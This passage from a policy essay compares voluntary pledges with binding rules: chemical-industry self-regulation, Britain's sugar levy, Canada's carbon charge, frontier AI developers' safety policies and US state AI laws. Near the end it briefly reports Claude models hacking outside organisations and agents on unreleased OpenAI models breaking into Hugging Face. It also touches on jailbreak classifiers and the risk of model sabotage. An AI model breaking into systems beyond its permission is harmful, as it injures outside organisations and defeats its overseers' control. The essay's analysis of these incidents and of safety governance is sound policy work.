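A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, so the company recovers much of what it spends on preventing one, while ordinary emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. Members could teach each other safer methods at the association's workshops, and each had a selfish reason to use them. Persuasion and shared knowledge seem to have worked where the company stood to gain.

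The programme may also have given members the better reputation they wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. If critics became more forgiving while emissions stayed the same, members had little reason to do more.

### Independent inspectors without a standard to enforce

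The association admitted that the programme had lost credibility and announced large changes in 2002. From 2005 it required members to have independent auditors examine their headquarters and a sample of their plants. Companies had to renew their certification every three years.

Third-party certification supplied the outside check that the original pledge lacked, but it had little measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible change in members' emissions compared with those of other plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could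 have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

The auditors' criteria probably explain much of this. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note in an early draft that a company had to show it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not that its emissions were below any particular level. A heavily polluting plant could therefore pass if its records were in order. By 2002, legislation also covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things.

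King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with the owners of American nuclear power stations, who set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Twice, the institute passed its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the nuclear programme, judged it highly successful and called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet".

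The nuclear industry also had far fewer companies, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that chemical companies faced. A power station that paid for extra safety had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival that didn't. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the nuclear programme's success came from the threat of a shutdown.

### Sugar in foods and sugar in drinks

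In 2016 the British government set food companies a voluntary target to cut the sugar in products that children eat most, such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate, by 20 per cent by 2020. The same year it announced a levy on soft drinks with added sugar, which began in April 2018. Producers pay nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. They now pay 19.4 pence a litre from 5 grams and 25.9 pence from 8 grams.

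The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) gives the results for both, along with those for some drinks that the levy did not cover.

| Products | Policy | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|
| **Foods sold in shops** | Voluntary target of 20% | −3.5% (2015–2020) |
| **Soft drinks** | Levy | −46% (2015–2020) |
| **Bottled milk drinks** | Voluntary target of 20% | −29.7% (2017–2020) |
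| **Blended juices** | Voluntary target of 5% | −2.8% (2017–2020) |
| **Milkshakes sold in cafés and restaurants** | Voluntary target of 20% | +12.7% (2017–2020) |

The average for foods combines very different results. Sugar fell by 14.9 per cent in breakfast cereals and 13.5 per cent in yogurts, but by only 0.9 per cent in chocolate. Sweet spreads showed an apparent fall of 10.1 per cent, largely because people bought more peanut butter. The total amount of sugar sold in these foods rose by 7.1 per cent, partly because people were eating at home during the first months of the pandemic.

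The levy does not account for the whole gap between 46 and 3.5 per cent. Sugar is easier to remove from lemonade, where a sweetener can replace it, than from a biscuit or a chocolate bar, where it also provides much of the bulk and texture. Drinks companies elsewhere have made large cuts under voluntary agreements. Food & Drink Technology's *Sugar in Dutch soft drinks decreases by 38.2% since 2012* (2025) reports that the Dutch industry beat its target of 30 per cent. The Australian Beverages Council's *Sugar Reduction Pledge Delivers 21% Drop in Sugar Content of Non-Alcoholic Beverages* claims a smaller fall, just short of a target of 25 per cent. Both figures come from the industries themselves, and the Dutch cut took twelve years, but they show that drinks companies can cut a good deal of sugar without a tax.

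British milk drinks are the hardest case to explain for the view that only the levy worked. They were exempt from it and still beat their voluntary target, though the percentage cut looks larger because it excludes the sugar naturally present in milk. Unlike biscuit makers, their producers also had an exemption to lose, since the Treasury had said it would reconsider the matter in 2020. Their position was similar to that of the nuclear companies, which also had a voluntary programme and a government that might intervene.

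Better evidence that the levy worked is that many producers cut sugar to just below 5 grams per 100 millilitres, the level at which the tax starts. The IFS, a British economic research institute, found that drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams made up 2 per cent of the litres sold before the levy and 10 per cent afterwards. Changing tastes or a general concern for health wouldn't lead so many companies to stop just below 5 grams, but the levy would, because a producer that went from 5.1 grams to 4.9 saved nearly 39 pence in tax on a two-litre bottle at today's rate.

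The levy also reduced the competitive disadvantage of cutting sugar. A company that made its cola less sweet still risked losing customers to a sweeter brand, but that brand's maker now had to pay the tax. The two years' notice gave producers time to change their recipes, and so many did that the levy raised £240 million in its first year instead of the £520 million the government had forecast. Nearly 80 per cent of the fall in sugar intake came from new recipes, according to the IFS, and the rest from people switching drinks.

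### How the levy has lasted

A Conservative government introduced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, and a Labour government decided in November 2025 to extend it. From January 2028 the tax will start at 4.5 grams of sugar per 100 ml and cover sweetened milk drinks. Producers never came to like the levy. According to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), they complained that the government was "moving the goalposts" after they had already brought 89 per cent of drinks below the threshold.

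In response to their objections, the government gave way on its proposed 4-gram threshold and April 2027 start date, and promised not to change the levy again during the current Parliament. The IFS expects the new rules to cut the average person's intake by only 0.3 calories a day, compared with 18 for the original levy.

By 2024, average sugar in drinks subject to the levy was 47.4 per cent below its 2015 level, according to Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction*, hardly lower than in 2020. Once a drink was under the threshold, its producer had no tax reason to cut sugar further. The levy kept its early gains, which is more than the voluntary programme for foods achieved.

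The government says it would be difficult to use taxes in the same way on food in general, and plans to rely on voluntary and regulatory measures instead. It intends to make large food companies report how healthy their sales are. Outsiders could then compare companies, but a company with poor figures would lose only goodwill.

### Canada's carbon charge

Canada's carbon-pricing law, which Parliament passed in 2018, was stricter than either British policy but did not last as long as intended. It put a charge on petrol, natural gas and other fuels from April 2019 in provinces that had no adequate system of their own, and it also priced the emissions of large industrial plants. The fuel charge began at 20 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, reached 80 dollars in April 2024 and was supposed to reach 170 by 2030. Three provinces challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in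 2021.

The government returned about 90 per cent of the revenue from the fuel charge to households. The payment didn't depend on how much fuel a family bought, so a family that used less fuel kept the money it saved. In 2024–25 a family of four in an Ontario city received $1,120. The charge was then about 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol and 15.3 cents on a cubic metre of natural gas. A family that used 2,000 litres and 2,000 cubic metres in a year paid roughly $660, which left it about $460 ahead.

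That sum leaves out higher prices for goods and any effect on wages and profits. Parliament's budget office found that the average household received more than it paid, but its estimates were less favourable when it included lost income. The government quoted the first estimates, and opponents of the charge quoted the second.

Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of the carbon charge. Many did not know they were receiving a rebate, and people substantially underestimated its size. Their beliefs about the rebate were more closely related to party loyalty than to the amount they received.

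The researchers then told some respondents how much their own household was getting. In a similar test they ran in Switzerland, this modestly raised support for the carbon tax. In Canada it did not help and may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. Information raised support in the surveys by Albrizio and colleagues, but the Canadian result suggests that it works less well once parties have taken sides, perhaps because people distrust figures from their opponents.

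These surveys date from the charge's early years, when the rebate was a line on the annual tax return. The government later switched to quarterly payments and in 2024 renamed them the Canada Carbon Rebate. By then the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, had long been promising to "axe the tax". A clearer payment from the start might have worked better, but researchers can no longer test that.

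The government also weakened its own case in October 2023 by suspending the charge on heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces. People elsewhere who heated their homes with natural gas asked why they should keep paying. After the government had made an exception for one region under pressure, nobody could be sure it would refuse the others.

Mark Carney became prime minister on 14 March 2025 and that day cut the fuel charge to zero, effective 1 April. His own Liberal Party had introduced it. Parliament was not sitting, but he didn't need its vote because the 2018 law let the cabinet change the rate by regulation. Fuel buyers had to pay the charge, but the government could drop it more easily than it could have repealed an ordinary tax.

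### Why the industrial price remained

Carney kept the price on large industrial emitters. A plant pays only for emissions above a benchmark for its industry, and earns credits it can sell if it emits less than that. Suppose a cement works emits 100,000 tonnes and its benchmark is 80,000. At $80 a tonne it pays $1.6 million, instead of the $8 million it would pay if every tonne were charged. But it still saves $80 for each tonne it cuts, so its incentive to reduce emissions is the same.

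The industrial carbon price may have lasted partly because companies had a stake in the policy that households lacked. Some had invested in cleaner equipment and held credits that would be worthless without a carbon price. But the industrial system also cost its payers much less on average, and it never appeared on a sign at a petrol station. Drivers saw the fuel charge during the worst inflation in decades, and they have far more votes than the owners of cement works. Any of these differences could explain why one part lasted, and we can't tell from a single country which mattered most.

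Industrial carbon pricing has been weakened in Alberta, though not repealed. The province, which runs its own version, froze its rate at $95 a tonne in May 2025 instead of letting it rise.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) offers a more general explanation. Patashnik studied what happened after the US Congress passed reforms that served the general public at the expense of organised interests. In 1986 Congress closed many tax loopholes in return for lower rates, but opened new ones over the following years. In 1996 it began to phase out farm subsidies linked to prices, then voted for emergency payments when prices fell and restored much of the old system in 2002.

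Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, so no remaining agency could easily bring the old controls back. New airlines entered the market, older ones rebuilt their networks around competition, and some of the companies that had done best under the old rules disappeared. Patashnik argues that a reform is more likely to last when it removes the institutions that supported the old policy and leads people to make investments that depend on the new one, and that these effects matter much more than public enthusiasm on the day of the vote.

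Britain's drinks levy fits this account. Producers have paid for new recipes, and most of their drinks are no longer taxed. Repeal would save them little and would help competitors that had not cut sugar. Canada's fuel charge created no comparable group. Some households bought electric cars or heat pumps, but the millions who gained from the rebate had made no investments that depended on it, and many did not know what they would lose.

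A binding rule therefore needs support, or at least tolerance, from the people who can repeal it and the voters they depend on, but not from everyone it binds. The British drinks levy survived even though drinks companies opposed it. In Canada, voters themselves paid the fuel charge, so the government had to keep persuading them as the rate rose. A government has much less persuading to do when a tax falls on a few companies, although those companies then have a reason to lobby.

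### Pledges without enforcement and laws without support

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, lasted for decades but did little to reduce pollution. It attracted new members and expelled nobody in its first ten years, partly because it had few measurable requirements. Canada's fuel charge was legally binding, and Canadians paid it on every litre of fuel they bought, but it was later repealed.

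The two failures call for different remedies. Chemical companies benefited from letting others pay for cleaner air, and more discussion among them would not have changed that. Later audits did not change it either, because a company could pass them without polluting less. To keep Canada's fuel charge, the government needed voters who would object to losing the rebate, or a law that made the cabinet ask Parliament before cutting the rate. A higher penalty for evasion would not have helped, because evasion did not end the charge.

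It is also harder for outsiders to tell that a voluntary pledge has failed than that a law has been repealed. The end of Canada's charge on 1 April 2025 was public knowledge. Researchers needed years of work on plant records to find that Responsible Care had not reduced its members' pollution, and they could do this only because a separate law, outside the association's control, required every large plant to report its toxic releases.

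## What became of AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

When frontier developers began to publish safety pledges in 2023, hardly any law dealt with the risks of their most capable models. Like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, they wrote the pledges themselves and judged their own progress. But Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, which would be much more expensive than improving management practices. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, without ever having had to stop under it, and nine months later chose to delay training its next model anyway.

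### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model. For example, terrorists might use a model to make a biological weapon, or a model might act on its own against its designers' intentions. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 for the models of the time and a stricter ASL-3 for the next level of risk. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, the policy required Anthropic to protect it against misuse and theft to the ASL-3 standard.

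In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and said it was "unilaterally adopting" them. It singled out its commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with the required safety procedures.

The levels above ASL-3 were the most expensive part of Anthropic's commitment, but Anthropic left them mostly undefined because nobody knew what safeguards would suit models several generations away. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

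Anthropic's safety policy contained an exception from the start, and the second version widened it. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments had become conditional in principle. Yet its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

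Anthropic hoped the policy would bind it for a few years while it persuaded other companies and governments that the danger was real. Inside the company, staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model and work faster to finish them. Competitors would copy the policy. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to make its case. Governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too difficult for one company.

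### What the policy achieved

The pressure inside the company seems to have worked. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop the misuse classifiers it activated in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, has explained why good researchers weren't enough. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply on every exchange, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold the models on their own platforms had to install the same protection. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership made it much harder for them to put the work off.

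Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, without the policy. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. Both judgements come from inside the company, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Some competitors built similar classifiers, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway.

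Competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to the policy within months, and by early 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had done so. But publishing a framework is much easier than following it, as the chemical industry's codes had shown.

In October 2024, Anthropic also reported some small breaches. It had finished a round of safety evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself, but the change relaxed a requirement it had just failed to meet.

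The attempt to build a consensus about risk largely failed. Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing the tests didn't prove that a beginner could use the model to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

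Anthropic could adopt the safeguards as a precaution, because a careful company has good reason to spend money on a classifier when it can't rule out that its model is dangerous. But that uncertainty is a weak argument for making the whole industry slow down, so Anthropic could not use it to persuade a competitor.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic attributed the change to ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that would be very hard for one company to provide. It could have defined those levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

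Competition connects the three reasons. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It is like a player in a prisoner's dilemma who has committed to cooperate while the other remains free to defect. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It changed the policy because it expected the situation to arise, so we don't know whether it would have paused under the old one.

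Williams and Freund also discuss how the prospect of a pause could bias Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The company decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and crossing the next one could have forced it to pause. Suppose the staff think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If that would require only a new safeguard, the company can adopt it and stop arguing about the evidence. If it would require a pause that costs 100 times as much, everyone whose job or shares depend on the model has a reason to look for signs that it hasn't crossed. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

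Anthropic's old policy required a detailed argument about the risk of models pursuing goals of their own once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, two weeks before the policy changed, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point. But it said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Version 3.0 of the policy then removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress.

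Karnofsky defended the new policy more warmly than most of its supporters. He thought companies know too little about future AI to choose good binding commitments years in advance, and that a bad commitment diverts people from more useful work. He worried, for instance, that Anthropic had concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights and neglected routine security. He also thought people work harder towards an ambitious goal they can reach than towards an impossible one. He saw no way to protect the weights against the most capable states within about two years without pausing development or slowing it nearly as much, perhaps for years.

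These are good reasons to make a commitment flexible, but not to let the company decide when to change it. The IMF, not the borrower, can waive or change an unsuitable loan condition. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and let an outside body release it from that promise when a safeguard proved useless. A suitable body might have been hard to find, since Anthropic says that independent reviewers with enough expertise and no conflicts of interest are scarce.

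Karnofsky also denied that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so his objection holds only if those companies would rather race than have everybody pause. In that case they would refuse even a fair agreement, and someone would have to pay or force them to join. Anthropic would still lose nothing by promising to pause only if those companies did too, because the promise would never take effect.

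### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It has moved security good enough to stop most state attackers to its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards that it could lower if competitors fell short, but now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

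The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and the company grades its own progress towards them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models and explain why it has decided to go ahead with them. The reports cover some unreleased models that the company uses internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

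Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it to. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the group of employees entitled to see unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely.

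Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, also contains promises that depend on competitors.

| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| **None will soon match its highly capable model** | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
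| **All those with such models, or about to have them, have strong safety measures** | To match or exceed their measures, and delay as needed until it can |
| **One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the first two rows, a highly capable model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, leading research teams. These are conditional commitments, but they leave a large gap. Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is in a close race and even one competitor has weak safeguards, which is also when a developer would be most tempted to cut back on safety.

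Keeping the promises also requires evidence about competitors' models, which competitors keep secret. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement. A competitor could help by showing that its safeguards work, but it has little reason to if this would also reveal how advanced its models are.

The softer goals have produced some results. Anthropic launched its planned projects on advanced security by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. The system was meant to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who had searched for jailbreaks for rewards. This goal was not trivial, since Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. But the company chose the goal, ran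 the comparison and judged the result itself, and none of this required it to delay a product.

The Risk Reports have received some outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses its coverage of unreleased models and the limits of its arguments. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, questioned the company's methods for assessing risk but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A reviewer who can publish such a disagreement makes a misleading report more embarrassing, but can't stop a release.

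### How binding the promise was

Many people outside Anthropic had believed its promise to pause was firm. The blogger thezvi collected their complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in AI safety, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had rebuked someone who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear. He insisted they were "very clear", but later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

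Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agreed with critics that early versions of the policy and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and said this showed poor judgement. Critics thought the company had gained from this impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and defend voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas replied that the policy was meant to make regulation more likely, by testing rules that governments could later adopt.

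The promise had only some elements of a binding commitment. The ASL-3 safeguards were fairly specific, but the trigger for them proved ambiguous, and Anthropic never fully defined the higher levels. The company ran most of the tests and decided how to interpret the results. Breaking the promise openly would have damaged its reputation and perhaps driven away employees. But the company could avoid an open breach by having its own board approve a revision.

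Anthropic had changed its own commitments before. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each safety level before its models reached the level below. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addressed didn't mainly come from such insiders. It may have been right, but because the company both set the standard and had to meet it, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible correction or just convenient for the company.

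Anthropic lost trust when it revised its policy. Karnofsky had pushed for the new policy for about a year, and it drew angry criticism and unfavourable headlines when it appeared. But the strongest objections came mainly from researchers and campaigners, not from the customers and investors on whom the company's income depended. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market before the end of the year, so the loss of trust evidently did not stop it from raising money.

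Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, then became more positive. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because they doubt that the company would have paused, and they think using the exception would have encouraged it to play down how much its models added to the risk. Even Habryka, who thinks Anthropic should answer for breaking its promise, considers the old policy unworkable and says that dropping it was right.

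A company that admits it may not pause corrects a false impression, but it also removes the pressure that impression created. Williams and Freund acknowledge that releasing a model after breaking a promise to pause would have attracted more attention than publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and releasing the model anyway. Chris Painter of METR raised a related worry that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that causes alarm. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments that Anthropic could still have made, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of highly capable models.

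Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could afford, but withdrew its promise to pause before the promise had required any sacrifice. In the terms of the earlier calculation, shame and goodwill outweighed the cost of a classifier, but the company was unwilling to test whether they would also outweigh the harm of falling behind competitors.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Other developers' pledges were often less specific than Anthropic's. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights, letting outsiders report weaknesses, and developing ways to identify AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer.

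In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

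These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company that guards its weights carefully but never describes how would score zero, and it may have good reason to say little, since a detailed description could help a thief. The low scores therefore don't prove that companies broke their commitments, but they do show that the public had no way to check whether most companies kept them.

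Companies made more demanding commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, later joined by four others, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They were to define the levels of risk they considered intolerable and explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

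Williams and Freund's count implies that 12 companies had frameworks by early 2026, a year after the deadline, so several of the 20 signatories had apparently published nothing comparable. The commitments included no penalty for failing to publish. Anthropic had also signed them, and its decision to stop promising a pause is hard to reconcile with what it agreed to in Seoul. The shared promise did not prevent that decision, perhaps because the other signatories had no right to object and, if they wanted to remain free to continue development themselves, no reason to.

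### Permission to loosen if others do

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made safeguards depend on their competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

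Such clauses may make developers more willing to adopt expensive safeguards, but they could also lead developers to weaken those safeguards when a competitor is less careful. Suppose two developers each have safeguards rated 10 for protection, and a third releases a powerful model with safeguards rated 4. Each of the first two could halve its protection to 5 without breaking its pledge, because it would still be more protective than the third.

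Once an agreement with a minimum-participation clause takes effect, its members remain bound by their promises whatever companies outside it do. But under the developers' separate clauses, each company decides for itself whether a competitor has behaved badly enough to justify loosening its own rules. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment makes it harder to loosen its rules secretly, but doesn't give anyone else a say in the decision.

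### The pauses of 2026

Some developers slowed down in 2026 although no law required them to. OpenAI paused some of its training and withheld a finished model. Withholding a finished model is especially costly because the developer has already paid to train it and immediately loses sales.

In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments and spending heavily to speed up AI research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly decisions the company had made, including delaying the release of its Mythos model and strictly filtering biological content. According to thezvi's account of the exchange, these steps did come at a substantial cost, but other legitimate considerations had forced the company to take several of them.

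Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article for a Swedish news site, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its safety policy in November, shortly before its stock market listing. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, criticised the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

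On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company had moved the start of pre-training, usually the first stage in turning a developer's research into a product, from November to January. The difference matters because a company that delays pre-training can keep selling its existing models, so most of the cost comes months later, when the next model comes out later than it would have.

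The delay was still long by the industry's standards. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half the lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders who could have been building new models.

Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, but earlier incidents may have influenced it indirectly. Claude models had hacked outside organisations earlier in the year, and Anthropic first told Congress that this was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, an explanation it later walked back. After that experience, a company might demand better safeguards before training a more capable model, even if nothing new has gone wrong.

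Security was clearly one motive. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and was building restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights and research secrets. Much of this spending protects the company's own property, so it doesn't require putting the public's interest first. The work on keeping its models' behaviour in line with human values is a better example of spending that largely benefits other people, though a developer also suffers when its model misbehaves.

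Reputation and expected regulation probably mattered too. Anthropic made the announcement, its first major one since its stock market listing, within weeks of the Future of Life Institute's criticism. In the same essay, Amodei called for laws that would let regulators block dangerous training. A company that expects such laws loses less by preparing early. Its call for them is also more credible if it has already accepted a delay, much as Jamaica's government became more credible after it gave up the IMF's money.

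Investors did not seem alarmed by the six-week delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that the company's shares were up 8 per cent, at $99. This doesn't support the idea that investors will immediately punish a developer for such a delay. But many things move the price of a newly listed share, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay either.

These decisions are evidence against the strongest form of the argument for binding rules, which is that developers won't accept near-term costs without them. They are weaker evidence about whether a promise would hold, since each company chose when to slow down and could resume at any time. Anthropic's account of the delay also fits Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without committing itself years ahead.

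Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. A longer pause would be a harder test of its commitment, particularly if a competitor released a better model during it. In April, thezvi had promised to publicly admit being wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that significantly hurt the company.

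## Laws and joint agreements that would bind AI developers

When Anthropic delayed its next model, Amodei called for laws that would let regulators block dangerous training. The laws that American states have passed so far are much milder, and mainly require a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, the first of these laws, became law on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have largely followed it.

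Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must cover topics such as how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects the model's weights, but the company chooses what to promise on each. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and a California Legislature analysis of the bill confirms that a company commits a violation if it breaks its own framework.

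The bill was stricter before it became law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give enough auditors time to set up in business, but the final law omits this requirement. According to another California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. The amendments also let developers withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public, as long as the state's emergency office receives a summary. That last change looks unfortunate because in July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

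New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became milder in the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after President Trump issued an order against state regulation of AI, as the National Law Review notes. She did so on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. But New York also created an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could tighten the duties without waiting for the legislature.

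Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The penalties match New York's. Illinois and New York require developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, Illinois requires developers to tell the authorities within 24 hours.

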